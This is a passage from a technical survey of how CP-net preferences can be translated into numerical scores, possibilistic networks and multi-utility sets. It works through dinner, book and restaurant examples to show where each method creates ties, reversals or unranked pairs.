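| meat to fish | vegetable soup, red wine | 2 → 4 |
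| meat to fish | vegetable soup, white wine | 3 → 5 |

All twelve pass, so subtracting each total from 7 gives a consistent utility. The weights also put the meat dinner (total 3) ahead of the fish dinner (total 4), although the diner left that pair unranked. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 would tie the two dinners at 3, and weights of 5, 4 and 3 would put the fish dinner ahead with the lower total, 5 against 7. All three sets of weights are consistent with everything she said.

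The rule often produces larger weights than consistency requires. In a chain of twenty two-valued attributes, the largest weight is 524,288, although weights from 1 to 20 would be enough. The larger weights leave more room for error, since every weight can change by almost a third in either direction without reversing a pair. With weights from 1 to 20, a change of 3% can reverse a pair.

If no attribute has more than a fixed number of parents, the time needed to compute the weights grows only with the square of the number of attributes. Comparing two outcomes then requires looking up one table entry per attribute for each outcome.

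### Penalties for circumstances and for groups of people

Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2011), in *Efficient Penalty Scoring Functions for Group Decision-making with TCP-nets*, extend these penalties to nets that also record which of two attributes matters more. An attribute's weight can then depend on the circumstances. For the smoker flying to his conference, the stopover would have a larger weight than business class if he flies KLM and a smaller one if he flies British Airways. The method covers only nets whose links form no cycle in any circumstance, and they leave cyclic preferences to future work.

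They then combine several people's scores, either by adding everyone's penalties, which corresponds to a utilitarian view of fairness, or by taking the largest penalty anyone suffers, which corresponds to an egalitarian one. They normalize the combined score, but a common scale doesn't remove all the arbitrariness. Suppose one person ranks three dinners x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x, both with penalties of 0, 1 and 2. Adding the penalties gives every dinner a total of 2. The first person's penalty for y could change to 0.5 or 1.5 without affecting their ranking or range of penalties, but y would win with a total of 1.5 in the first case and lose with 2.5 in the second.

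### Comparing strings instead of totals

Domshlak and colleagues also describe a lexicographic version, which needs no weights. Each outcome gets a string with one digit per attribute, with parents placed before their children. For two-valued attributes, the digit is 1 if the attribute has its preferred value and 0 otherwise. The outcome with the higher digit at the first position where two strings differ ranks higher. A worsening flip lowers the flipped attribute's digit and can otherwise change only later digits, so the resulting outcome always ranks lower.

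The published definition mistakenly gives each attribute its own string and keeps only the lowest, which records only the first violation. All four dinners with fish as the main course would then get the string 011 and tie, although the diner's preferences rank them strictly. The proof in the paper compares strings that record every violation, and with those strings the ranking is consistent.

The totals can tie two different outcomes, but the full strings never do. Domshlak and colleagues think the totals therefore distort the diner's preferences less, since a tie between two unranked outcomes still leaves the choice to the user. They also suggest combining the methods, so that one outcome ranks above another if both methods rank it higher, or if one does and the other has a tie. If the methods rank two outcomes in opposite orders, the pair stays unranked.

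Suppose a traveller unconditionally likes a pool, breakfast and parking, and the pool comes first in the string. A hotel with only a pool has a total penalty of 2, and a hotel with everything except a pool has a penalty of 1. The second hotel has the better total, but its string, 011, ranks below the first hotel's, 100. The combined method therefore leaves the pair unranked, as her statements do. But it ranks a hotel with only a pool above one with only breakfast, which her statements do not, because their totals tie and the pool comes first in the string. In the three-attribute dinner, combining the methods makes no difference, since weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same order as the strings.

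### Why the translation is only approximate

The penalties rank pairs of outcomes that the CP-net leaves unranked. Soft constraints can instead take their values from a partially ordered set, in which some values are incomparable. Domshlak and colleagues show that every consistent CP-net has an exact equivalent of this kind, but their construction gives each outcome its own value, so it is as long as a list of all the outcomes.

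They nevertheless call CP-nets and soft constraints incomparable in expressive power, because each can express orders that the other cannot. For example, soft constraints cannot represent a CP-net whose outcomes form a cycle. If all the outcomes in a cycle are treated as tied, an equivalent set of soft constraints always exists. But no algorithm can construct it in polynomial time for every net unless P = NP, because comparing two outcomes is easy with soft constraints and hard with CP-nets.

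Conversely, there are rankings that no CP-net implies. Domshlak and colleagues construct soft constraints on three two-valued attributes in which the two worst outcomes have values of 0.8 and 0.7 and differ in more than one attribute. To imply that order, a CP-net would need a chain of single-attribute flips from the second-worst outcome to the worst. The chain would have to pass through an outcome ranked between them, and no such outcome exists.

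### Ranks that also speed up comparisons

Comparing the penalties of two outcomes can show that one does not rank above the other, but it doesn't show that the stated preferences rank the two at all. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (Laing, Thwaites and Gosling, 2019) presents a score that also helps determine whether they do. It works for acyclic nets whose attributes can have any finite number of values.

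In their method, an outcome's rank is a sum of points for its attributes, and a higher rank is better. An attribute X contributes

(product of 1/n_Y over the ancestors Y of X) × (d_X + 1) × (n_X − k + 1)/n_X.

Here n_X is the number of values of X, d_X is the number of paths leading down from X in the net, and k is the position of the chosen value in its row, with 1 for the best. The ancestors of X are its parents, their parents and so on. The factor d_X + 1 is the same path count that gave the smallest possible penalties for two-valued attributes. Dividing by the ancestors' numbers of values keeps an ancestor dominant even when it has many values and the steps between them are small. The last factor falls in equal steps because the net does not specify how much worse each value is than the one before.

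For the dinner, the main course contributes 3 points if it is meat and 1.5 if it is fish. The soup contributes 1 point if it suits the main course and 0.5 otherwise, and the wine contributes 0.25 if it suits the soup and 0.125 otherwise. From best to worst, the dinners' total points are 4.25, 4.125, 3.75, 3.625, 2.75, 2.625, 2.25 and 2.125, which is the same order as with the penalties.

Laing and colleagues then calculate the least that improving each attribute can raise the rank, after subtracting the largest possible loss from its children. This is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the main course, 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 for the soup, and 0.125 for the wine. They prove that if the net implies that o is better than o′, the rank of o exceeds that of o′ by at least the sum of these amounts over the attributes in which the two outcomes differ.

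This settles the diner's unranked pair without any search. The meat dinner has a rank of 3.625 and the fish dinner 2.75, a difference of 0.875. Because the dinners differ in main course and wine, the meat dinner's rank would have to be at least 1.125 higher if the net implied that it was better. The net can't imply that the fish dinner is better either, because the fish dinner's rank is lower. The pair must therefore be incomparable.

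When the difference is large enough, the program still has to look for a chain of flips. It starts from the lower outcome and tries one improvement after another, dropping any branch whose rank is already too close to the target's. To see how much this helps, Laing and colleagues compared rank pruning with two older ways of dropping branches that also never miss an answer:

- suffix fixing lists the attributes with parents first, and once the last few attributes match the target, it never changes them again;
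- penalty pruning requires the remaining penalty to be at least as large as the number of attributes that still differ from the target.

The researchers tested all seven combinations of the three methods: each alone, in pairs and all together. For each size of net, they generated 100 random acyclic CP-nets and asked ten random questions about each, so every average comes from 1,000 questions. The nets had 3 to 10 attributes when all attributes had two values, and 3 to 8 when attributes could have up to five values. They recorded how many outcomes the program visited and how long it took.

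Rank pruning was by far the best single method on both measures, and it scaled better to larger nets. Every combination that included it outperformed every combination without it. Adding another method always reduced the average number of outcomes visited, but it didn't always save time, because each extra test also takes time. For two-valued attributes, the fastest combination was rank pruning with suffix fixing. With up to five values, using all three methods was slightly faster, though Laing and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear in larger nets. Neither combination was significantly faster than rank pruning alone.

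These results are for small, randomly generated nets. People's preferences may have a more regular structure, and the hardest questions arise in nets with many more than ten attributes.

The ranks remain easy to compute in large nets. The time needed to rank one outcome grows at most with the fourth power of the number of attributes. Most of that time goes to processing the arrows, which a program needs to do only once to rank many outcomes. The program can also rank the available outcomes, such as the seats left on a flight, without considering the others.

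### When people also compare whole outcomes

Shoppers state general rules but also choose one particular product over another, and a program's designer may want the utility function to respect those choices too. Brafman and Domshlak found that their guarantee can fail in this case, because a utility function with the original compact structure may no longer exist once someone adds explicit rankings of outcomes to the general statements.

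Suppose the traveller who cares about journey times and airlines says only that a shorter journey and a better airline are improvements, all else being equal. A sum of separate points for journey and airline fits these statements. If her choices then show that the journey matters more before a talk and the airline matters more otherwise, no such sum fits. The score now needs a table that gives points for each combination of journey and talk. It fits her preferences again if, for example, a shorter journey earns 3 points before a talk and 1 point otherwise, and the better airline always earns 2.

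In this example, the table to add is easy to see. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) shows how a program can find suitable tables using only comparisons and a preset limit on the size of the groups of attributes.

### Fitting a score to examples

The method of Bigot and colleagues introduces one unknown number for every combination of values of every group of attributes up to the size limit. With ten two-valued attributes and groups of at most two, there are 20 unknowns for single values and 180 for pairs of values, or 200 in total. Allowing groups of three raises the total to 1,160, more than the 1,024 possible outcomes, so the limit has to stay small.

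Each example then becomes a linear inequality. If someone prefers o to o′, then

(sum of the unknowns that apply to o) ≥ (sum of the unknowns that apply to o′) + σ,

where σ is any fixed positive number, such as 0.1. If she finds the two equally good, the sums must be equal. The margin σ is there because linear programming, the standard method for solving such systems, can't handle strict inequalities. It excludes nothing important, since multiplying a consistent score by a large enough number makes all its differences at least σ.

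For the soup-and-wine dinner, the example "fish-white is better than fish-red" becomes

U(fish) + U(white) + U(fish, white) ≥ U(fish) + U(red) + U(fish, red) + σ.

Bigot and colleagues illustrate the result with a meal of beef or fish, red or white wine, and lemon or mustard. The person prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon, so no additive score fits. Two tables are enough:

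| Main course and wine | Points | Main course and condiment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| beef, red | 5 | beef, lemon | 3 |
| beef, white | 2 | beef, mustard | 7 |
| fish, red | 1 | fish, lemon | 5 |
| fish, white | 4 | fish, mustard | 2 |

Beef scores 12 and fish scores 3 with red wine and mustard, but fish scores 9 and beef scores 5 with white wine and lemon. The totals match the person's whole ranking of the eight meals, including two ties.

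If the inequalities have no solution, either the examples contradict each other or the groups are too small. Groups that contain all the attributes can fit any consistent set of examples, but they again require one number per outcome. For a fixed limit on group size, the number of unknowns and inequalities grows only polynomially with the number of attributes and examples. This matters for online shopping, the application Bigot and colleagues have in mind, where they say each step should take at most a quarter of a second and the whole session at most 20 minutes.

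They also give an efficient learning procedure with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With enough examples, the learned score will very likely rank most new pairs correctly, provided the new pairs come from the same source as the examples. This is weaker than the guarantee for Domshlak and colleagues' weights, which rule out every reversal.

A solution is guaranteed to match only the examples it was fitted to and whatever follows from them. Suppose the diner answers three questions about soup and wine, preferring fish-white to fish-red, vegetable-red to vegetable-white, and fish-white to vegetable-white. A score with 1 point for fish soup and 3 for a matching wine fits all three answers, but it still ranks vegetable-red above fish-red, the same reversal those points produced before. A fourth question, about the two soups with red wine, would rule it out.

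A program can ask about every flip when there are four dinners, but ten two-valued attributes produce far too many flips to ask about in 20 minutes. If the diner can state her preferences as rules, the program can generate the comparisons itself and add her actual choices as further examples.

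## Do rankings based on the worst violation avoid reversals?

When a program adds up penalties, many small violations can outweigh a large one, so the penalties near the top of a net have to be large. A program can avoid this by judging each outcome only by its most serious violation. Suppose the penalty is 2 for the wrong soup and 1 for the wrong wine:

| Dinner | Violations | Worst violation | Sum |
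|---|---|---|---|
| Fish-white | none | 0 | 0 |
| Fish-red | wine | 1 | 1 |
| Vegetable-red | soup | 2 | 2 |
| Vegetable-white | soup and wine | 2 | 3 |

The two vegetable-soup dinners tie at 2, although the diner prefers red wine with vegetable soup. When the diner gets the less preferred soup, the wine makes no difference to the score. *Preference Modeling with Possibilistic Networks and Symbolic Weights* (Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues, 2016) calls this a "drowning" effect.

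The score ties these dinners but reverses none. It also produces no reversals in any acyclic net with two-valued attributes if every attribute has a larger penalty than each of its children. A worsening flip adds the penalty of the flipped attribute and can remove only its children's penalties, which are smaller, so the worst violation cannot become less serious. If the penalty were 2 for the wrong wine and 1 for the wrong soup, fish-red would score 2 and vegetable-red 1, which is a reversal.

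A parent's penalty only has to exceed each child's penalty, not their sum, so the numbers can stay small. With 20 attributes, each a parent of all the later ones, penalties from 20 down to 1 are enough, while ranking by total penalty would require a largest penalty of 524,288. The drawback is that many outcomes tie. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 outcomes but at most 11 different scores. If a single attribute has the largest penalty, the 512 outcomes that violate it all tie.

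The leximin rule breaks such ties by cancelling the violations that two outcomes share and comparing the worst of those that remain. Vegetable-red and vegetable-white share the wrong soup, but vegetable-white also has the wrong wine, so vegetable-red ranks higher. If all the penalties are different, leximin gives the same order as the lexicographic strings of Domshlak and colleagues, with the attributes listed from the largest penalty to the smallest.

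### Priorities without numbers

Possibilistic logic gives each logical formula a priority between 0 and 1, which expresses how important it is to satisfy that formula. The diner's rule about vegetable soup becomes the formula "if vegetable soup, then red wine". In the version that *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois, Prade and Touazi, 2013) describes, an outcome that satisfies every formula has a satisfaction level of 1. Any other outcome has a level of 1 minus the highest priority among the formulas it violates. With priorities of 0.6 for soup and 0.3 for wine, both vegetable-soup dinners have a level of 0.4 because both violate the soup formula, so they tie again.

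But the diner never stated any priorities. Kaci and Prade's 2008 paper, *Mastering the Processing of Preferences by Using Symbolic Priorities in Possibilistic Logic*, proposed representing them with letters instead of assigning them numbers. A program then ranks one outcome above another only if the comparison holds for all the numbers the letters could stand for. Otherwise it leaves the pair unranked, which is impossible with a single numerical score.

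Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2018), in *Possibilistic preference networks*, apply this idea to the graph and tables of a CP-net. The best value in each row gets 1, and each worse value gets a letter for an unknown number between 0 and 1, called a symbolic weight. An outcome's satisfaction level is either the product or the minimum of its table entries. In the soup-and-wine dinner, let s be the weight of vegetable soup, r the weight of red wine with fish soup, and w the weight of white wine with vegetable soup:

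| Dinner | Entries (soup, wine) | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish-white | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fish-red | (1, r) | r | r |
| Vegetable-red | (s, 1) | s | s |
| Vegetable-white | (s, w) | sw | min(s, w) |

The product ranks fish-white first and vegetable-red above vegetable-white, because sw is always less than s. It doesn't rank fish-red against either vegetable-soup dinner, because r could be larger or smaller than s and sw. The minimum leaves the same pairs unranked, but it guarantees only that vegetable-red is at least as good as vegetable-white, because the two tie if w is larger than s.

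Pareto dominance ranks one outcome above another if none of its entries is lower than the other's corresponding entry and at least one is higher. If no inequalities relate letters from different tables, this gives the same ranking as the product.

Adding the inequality s < r makes the wrong soup worse than the wrong wine. The product then gives the diner's whole order, since r > s > sw. Pareto dominance still can't rank fish-red against vegetable-red, because fish-red has the better soup entry and the worse wine entry. Symmetric Pareto dominance allows one outcome's entries to be reordered before the comparison, so it can compare r with s. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that symmetric Pareto dominance always agrees with the product when the only known inequalities are between single weights.

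Replacing the letters with numbers removes this protection. If s is 0.5 and r is 0.2, vegetable-red ranks above fish-red, which is a reversal. The product and the minimum can also rank two outcomes in opposite orders. For example, entries of 0.1 and 0.9 have a higher product but a lower minimum than entries of 0.2 and 0.2.

A row in these networks also implies less than the same row in a CP-net. A preference for fish soup means only that the best dinner with fish soup is better than the best dinner with vegetable soup. These networks can therefore represent the preferences of the diner who has no favourite soup and only wants a matching wine, even though that diner's tables contradicted each other when read as a CP-net. Both soups get 1, both matching dinners have a product of 1, and both mismatched dinners have a lower product.

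### The claim of an exact match

Kaci and Prade noticed that a CP-net ranks some pairs that their letters leave unranked, because the CP-net gives parents priority over children. They considered this priority debatable, but added inequalities that make violating a parent's preference worse than violating a child's. They stated without proof that the resulting ranking is exactly the CP-net's. Their rule cancels equal entries and applies symmetric Pareto dominance to the rest.

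Dubois and colleagues tested the claim on three small patterns of arrows:

| Arrows | Worst violation | Symmetric Pareto | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents with one child | ties ranked pairs | exact | exact |
| One parent with two children | ties ranked pairs | leaves a ranked pair unranked | exact |
| A chain of three attributes | ranks an unranked pair | exact | ranks an unranked pair |

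Symmetric Pareto dominance can fail to rank two outcomes when a parent variable has two children. Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. She wants fish soup and red wine with meat, and vegetable soup and white wine with fish. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine violates two preferences. Fish with the same soup and wine violates only one, but she prefers the meat dinner because the two differ only in the main course. Symmetric Pareto dominance ranks one dinner above another only if each violation in the better dinner can be matched with a different violation in the worse one that is at least as serious. Two violations can't be matched with one, so the pair is left unranked.

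In the earlier dinner example, a chain of three attributes, the CP-net does not rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. Leximin ranks the meat dinner higher because the fish dinner has the wrong main course, which is the most serious violation.

Leximin never reverses a pair in an acyclic net with two-valued attributes, provided parents have priority. A worsening flip creates new violations only in the flipped attribute and some of its children, and the flipped attribute's violation is the most serious of these. But leximin may rank pairs that the person left unranked.

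Dubois and colleagues conclude that symmetric Pareto dominance has the opposite limitation, ranking only pairs that the CP-net also ranks, and that it matches the CP-net exactly if no attribute has more than one child. Both statements hold if changing any one parent always reverses the child's preference, as in their three patterns, but not in general. Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish and vegetable soup to fish soup, and wants red wine unless the soup and main course are both fish. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine violates only the wine preference, while fish with vegetable soup and red wine violates only the main-course preference, so parent priority ranks the meat dinner higher. But the only way to improve the fish dinner is to replace the fish with meat, which gives the best possible dinner. No chain of improvements leads from the fish dinner to the meat dinner with white wine,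 so the CP-net leaves the pair unranked.

Dubois and colleagues also question whether an exact match is desirable. They find it troublesome that a CP-net can rank two violations by children as less serious than one by their parent, yet can't rank a violation by a child and a grandchild against one by the parent. If a grandchild matters less than a child, the second comparison should be easier. But a CP-net doesn't weigh violations against each other. In the dinner with two children, the ranking follows from the diner's preference for meat, all else being equal. In the chain, the two dinners also have different wines, and her stated preferences don't determine how much that difference matters.

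### Constraints between products

The weight of the parent with two children must be smaller than the product of its children's weights. Comparisons between single weights cannot provide this inequality, so Ben Amor and colleagues allow constraints between products in *Expressivity of Possibilistic Preference Networks with Constraints*. For each worsening flip, a program writes the inequality between the two outcomes' products and cancels the weights that appear on both sides. The result is the domination condition in multiplied form, with letters instead of numbers.

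The three-attribute dinner needs only three constraints. Let m be the weight of fish as the main course, p the weight of vegetable soup with meat, and q the weight of fish soup with fish. With r and w for the wrong wines as before, the constraints are

m < p, p < r and q < w.

Meat with vegetable soup and white wine has the product pw, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine has m. If p is 0.5 and m is 0.4, the meat dinner ranks higher when w is 0.9 and lower when w is 0.6. The program therefore leaves this pair unranked, as the diner did, and ranks the other 27 pairs in her order. Ben Amor and colleagues' holiday-home example, with a car park as a fourth attribute, has 120 pairs of outcomes. Three constraints are again enough to reproduce the CP-net's ranking exactly.

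For acyclic nets with two-valued attributes, they prove that the product ranking never reverses a pair, even without constraints. In any chain of improvements, at least one attribute changes while all its ancestors stay fixed. Its preferred value therefore stays the same throughout, so it can change only once, from the worse value to the better. The final outcome then satisfies a preference that the first outcome violates, so the first cannot be at least as good in every entry. With the constraints added, the product ranking also includes every strict preference that the CP-net implies.

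It is harder to show that the constraints never add anything missing from the CP-net. Ben Amor and colleagues' proof that the two match exactly relied on a conjecture that the CP-net ranks one outcome above another if the first violates only some of the preferences that the second violates. Dubois and colleagues had treated this as known. Wilson, Dubois and Prade (2019) returned to the question in *CP-Nets, π-pref Nets, and Pareto Dominance*.

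For two-valued attributes and acyclic nets, the conjecture follows by induction. Set aside an attribute without children, say the wine, and suppose a chain of improvements already takes the remaining attributes from the worse outcome to the better one. We only have to fit the wine into this chain:

- If the better outcome has the right wine, we follow the chain and correct the wine at the end if necessary.
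- If the better outcome has the wrong wine, so does the worse one. When the two wines are the same, we leave the wine alone. When they differ, we correct the wine first, and the later changes make it wrong again.

If the outcomes already agree on everything except the wine, a single improvement is enough.

Even with the conjecture settled, the proof of an exact match has a gap. It covers only the comparisons that follow from the constraints by transitivity. Constraints between products can also be multiplied together, and the proof doesn't show that doing so never ranks a pair the CP-net leaves unranked.

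### Whole-number penalties

An OCF-network replaces the unknown weights with whole-number penalties and adds them up. The name comes from ordinal conditional functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988 to describe degrees of belief. For preferences, 0 means fully acceptable and higher numbers are worse. Every row of every table must contain a 0.

Suppose vegetable soup has a penalty of 3, red wine with fish soup 2, and white wine with vegetable soup 1. The four dinners then have total penalties of 0, 2, 3 and 4, going from the diner's favorite to the least favorite. Raising one-half to the power of each total gives 1, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, which are the products in a possibilistic network with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The two models therefore rank the dinners the same way.

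Eichhorn, Fey and Kern-Isberner proved in 2016 that an OCF-network can always agree with a CP-net's strict preferences if its penalties meet certain constraints. According to Ben Amor and colleagues, these constraints correspond to the following condition for two-valued attributes. For every attribute with children,

smallest penalty of the attribute > sum of the largest penalties of its children.

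This is the strict form of the quick test for UCP-nets, so it too can require larger numbers than necessary. The test's extra assumption about lowest numbers holds here because every row contains a 0.

Like any numerical score, an OCF-network can't leave the two dinners in the three-attribute example unranked, as the letters can.

### Ties, reversals and unranked pairs

The table covers acyclic nets with two-valued attributes and no indifference. It counts a tie only if the CP-net ranks the pair.

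| Model | Ties | Reversals | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst violation, each parent's penalty above each child's | yes | no | none |
| Worst violation, a child's penalty above its parent's | possible | possible | none |
| Leximin, all penalties different and parents' above children's | no | no | none |
| Product of letters, no constraints | no | no | some that the CP-net ranks |
| Product of letters, constraints between products | no | no | only pairs that the CP-net also leaves unranked |
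| OCF-network that meets the condition | no | no | none |
| OCF-network that violates the domination condition | possible | possible | none |

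## What does a consistent score claim that the person never said?

A consistent score must order or tie every pair of options, including pairs that the stated preferences leave unranked. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (Ahmed and Mouhoub, 2021) describes a library reader who prefers fiction to nonfiction and paper books to electronic ones, all else being equal. Her statements don't rank an electronic novel against a printed history book, because each is better on one attribute.

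| Book | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction, paper | 3 | 3 |
| Fiction, electronic | 2 | 1 |
| Nonfiction, paper | 1 | 2 |
| Nonfiction, electronic | 0 | 0 |

The first score gives 2 points for fiction and 1 for paper, and the second gives 1 for fiction and 2 for paper. Both are consistent with everything the reader said. A library that used the first score would recommend the electronic novel over the printed history book, as if she had said genre matters more than medium. A score that gave 1 point for each would tie the two books.

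Independent attributes leave most pairs unranked, because one outcome ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every attribute. With ten independent two-valued attributes, the stated preferences rank 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs. The score alone determines how the outcomes in the other 89% compare. With four such attributes, 1,680,384 strict rankings agree with everything the person said, and a score without ties represents just one of them.

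Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, point out that each dependency between attributes removes at least one incomparable pair. Three independent attributes leave 9 of 28 pairs incomparable, while the dinner example, which also has three attributes, leaves only one.

### Silence and indifference

Giving two outcomes equal scores can also add a claim the person never made. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) describes a town whose rules forbid dogs, expressly allow residents to have a cat or not, and don't mention bobcats. A resident who wants to keep a bobcat thinks he may because no rule forbids it, but the mayor thinks he should have asked first. In a CP-net of the rules, having a cat is exactly as good as not having one, while having a bobcat is incomparable with not having one. A score that ignores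 both animals gives equal numbers in both cases, so it represents bobcats as expressly allowed, while a score with a penalty for bobcats would represent them as forbidden.

Calegari and colleagues call two outcomes strongly incomparable if no series of flips connects them, even one that mixes flips to better outcomes with flips to worse ones. A house with a bobcat and a house without one are strongly incomparable, because the rules don't rank any flip of that attribute. The reader's two books are weakly incomparable. Flips connect them through the paper novel, which is better than both, but no series in which every flip makes the outcome worse leads from either book to the other.

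They regard weak incomparability as easier to fix, since the person already has preferences about every attribute and one can add a dependency between attributes. But the reader would have to change her mind. A genuine dependency between two-valued attributes reverses a preference in some circumstance. It might make electronic books better when the book is nonfiction, for instance, but she has said that paper is always better. Asking her which attribute matters more would rank the two books without contradicting anything she said.

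### When the result is uncertain

The soup-and-wine dinner has no incomparable pairs, so fish-white, fish-red, vegetable-red and vegetable-white can be scored 4, 3, 2, 1 or 10, 3, 2, 1, and both sets of scores represent the diner's preferences exactly. The two sets can still lead to different choices when she doesn't know which combination she will get.

Suppose one restaurant has fish soup but only red wine. Another has only white wine, and there is an even chance that its fish delivery will fail and it will serve vegetable soup. The first restaurant offers the second-best dinner for certain, and the second offers an even chance of the best or the worst. Programs usually compare such options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average:

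- with scores of 4, 3, 2, 1, the gamble is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so the program chooses the certain dinner;
- with scores of 10, 3, 2, 1, the gamble is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the program takes the gamble.

The diner's tables don't favour either choice, and Boutilier and colleagues explicitly leave attitudes to risk out of their model. To find the missing number, one could describe a gamble that gives her the best dinner with probability p and the worst dinner otherwise, then ask what p would make it exactly as good as fish-red for certain. If the worst dinner has utility 0 and the best has 1, fish-red has utility p. The first score implies that p is 2/3 and the second that it is 2/9.

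Scores designed to prevent reversals are a poor guide to how much risk a person would accept. In the earlier chain of twenty attributes, the penalties could run from 1 for the last attribute up to 20 for the first, or double at each step up to 524,288. Suppose a program must choose between an outcome that violates only the last preference and a gamble that gives either a perfect outcome or one that violates only the first preference. It takes the gamble if the chance of a violation is below 1 in 20 with the smaller penalties, or below 1 in 524,288 with the doubling ones. The person never said she was that cautious. The program doubled the penalties to protect the ranking from errors, but the expected-utility calculation uses their sizes as if they measured her caution.

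A ranking does settle some choices between gambles. An even chance of fish-white or vegetable-red is better than an even chance of fish-red or vegetable-white, whatever consistent numbers the program uses. At every level in the ranking, the first gamble is at least as likely to give a meal that good or better, and at some levels it is more likely. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. This rule doesn't settle the choice between the two restaurants.

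### Using several utilities at once

A program can keep the gaps in someone's preferences by using a set U of utility functions instead of one. The rule is

x ⪰ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If the functions rank two outcomes differently, the outcomes are incomparable. The two library scores together represent the reader's preferences exactly, because they rank every pair the same way except the electronic novel and the printed history book. Two functions are also enough for the three-attribute dinner. One gives the main course, soup and wine weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the other gives them weights of 5, 4 and 3. The two functions rank the one unranked pair in opposite orders and the other 27 pairs in the same order.

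Such a set exists for any transitive relation in which every outcome is at least as good as itself. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits this result to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok, and adds that no other relation can have one. A simple construction uses one function for each outcome z, with u_z(x) = 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. If x ⪰ y, then x is at least as good as z whenever y is, so no function gives x a lower number than y. If x ⪰ y does not hold, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x.

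This construction needs 1,024 functions for ten two-valued attributes, so in practice it matters whether a small set will do. Requiring a finite set is a serious restriction when there are infinitely many outcomes. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, find that the conditions for representing incomplete preferences are surprisingly weak in every case they study without that requirement, including those that require continuous functions.

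The individual functions may be less informative than a consistent utility. For example, one function could score only a book's genre and another only its medium. Together they represent the reader's preferences exactly, but the first gives a paper novel and an electronic one the same score, although she prefers one to the other. Evren's *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (2012) identifies which preferences over gambles can be represented by a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of utilities that each preserve both strict preference and indifference.

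For gambles, the main theorem is in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004). It drops the usual assumption that a person can compare every pair of gambles, but keeps independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, preserves the preference between them. Continuity means that if a preference holds at every step along two converging sequences of gambles, it also holds between their limits. If there are finitely many outcomes, transitive preferences satisfy both conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every function in U. The theorem also covers infinitely many outcomes if they form a compact space, such as all sums of money from 0 to 1,000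 dollars.

The diner can narrow her set of utility functions by answering questions. Suppose she prefers fish-red to an even chance of the best or worst dinner, but would give it up for a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst. On the scale from 0 to 1, the utility of fish-red is then between 0.5 and 0.75. This excludes the score of 10, 3, 2, 1, which puts fish-red at 2/9, but not the score of 4, 3, 2, 1, which puts it at 2/3. If the chance of the best dinner is 60%, some of the remaining functions rank the gamble higher and others rank fish-red higher. A program that keeps the whole set can detect that her answers don't settle this choice, and ask her.

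The set is not quite unique, because it represents the same preferences if we add to it positive multiples of its functions, sums of them, constants, and limits of all these. If the preferences are complete, a single function is enough, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

A 2002 draft of the same paper, circulated under the pseudonym Manolo, compares the set with a single utility that preserves all strict preferences and indifferences. Under the theorem's conditions, one can construct such a utility by listing enough functions from the set, multiplying them by positive weights that shrink quickly, and adding the results. The total is higher for the better of any two ranked gambles. But different weights order the unranked pairs differently, so choosing the weights amounts to a judgment that the person never made, and one can't recover her original preferences from the total.

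Maximizing the single utility finds only one undominated option, while comparing options by the whole set of utility functions finds all of them. The difference matters when the functions belong to different people. Suppose two friends are choosing among three restaurants. The first friend's utilities are 3, 0 and 1, and the second's are 0, 3 and 1. Neither of the first two restaurants is better than the third for both friends. Yet any weighted sum of their utilities is higher for one of the first two, so a program that ranks restaurants by such a sum will never recommend the third as a compromise.

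Economists explain the functions in U in several ways. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes a person who is unsure about her future tastes or attitude to risk, with one function for each possibility. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that incomplete preferences can come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both. The explanation affects what a program should do about a gap in the preferences. More information can fill in missing beliefs, and time may settle someone's tastes, but information and time might not help if the functions belong to two friends who disagree.

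### Choosing without any utility

A program often needs only the best outcome, which it can find from an acyclic CP-net without numbers. It works from parents to children, as in a UCP-net, and keeps any values already fixed by circumstances. Boutilier and colleagues call this a forward sweep and show that its running time grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

The sweep works because we can start from any outcome with the fixed values and set the other attributes one at a time, in the same order, to the values the sweep assigns. Each step either improves the outcome or leaves it unchanged. Every starting point leads to the same final outcome, so that outcome is better than all the others with the fixed values.

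Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a medical record that has six parts, including a CT scan, an X-ray and a physician's notes. The physician's preferences cover 432 possible layouts. By default, the sweep hides the CT scan and the notes and shows the X-ray with its regions marked. If a viewer zooms in on part of the CT scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and repeats the sweep, which now shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

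The sweep also works for some nets with cycles. Suppose a diner chooses the food first in restaurants and wants a wine to suit it, but at home she chooses the wine first and wants food to suit it. The net has an arrow each way between food and wine, but only one of them matters once the place is fixed. Gimenez and Mengin prove in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* that a sweep never gets stuck, whatever values it chooses, exactly when the net agrees with a ranking from a lexicographic preference tree.

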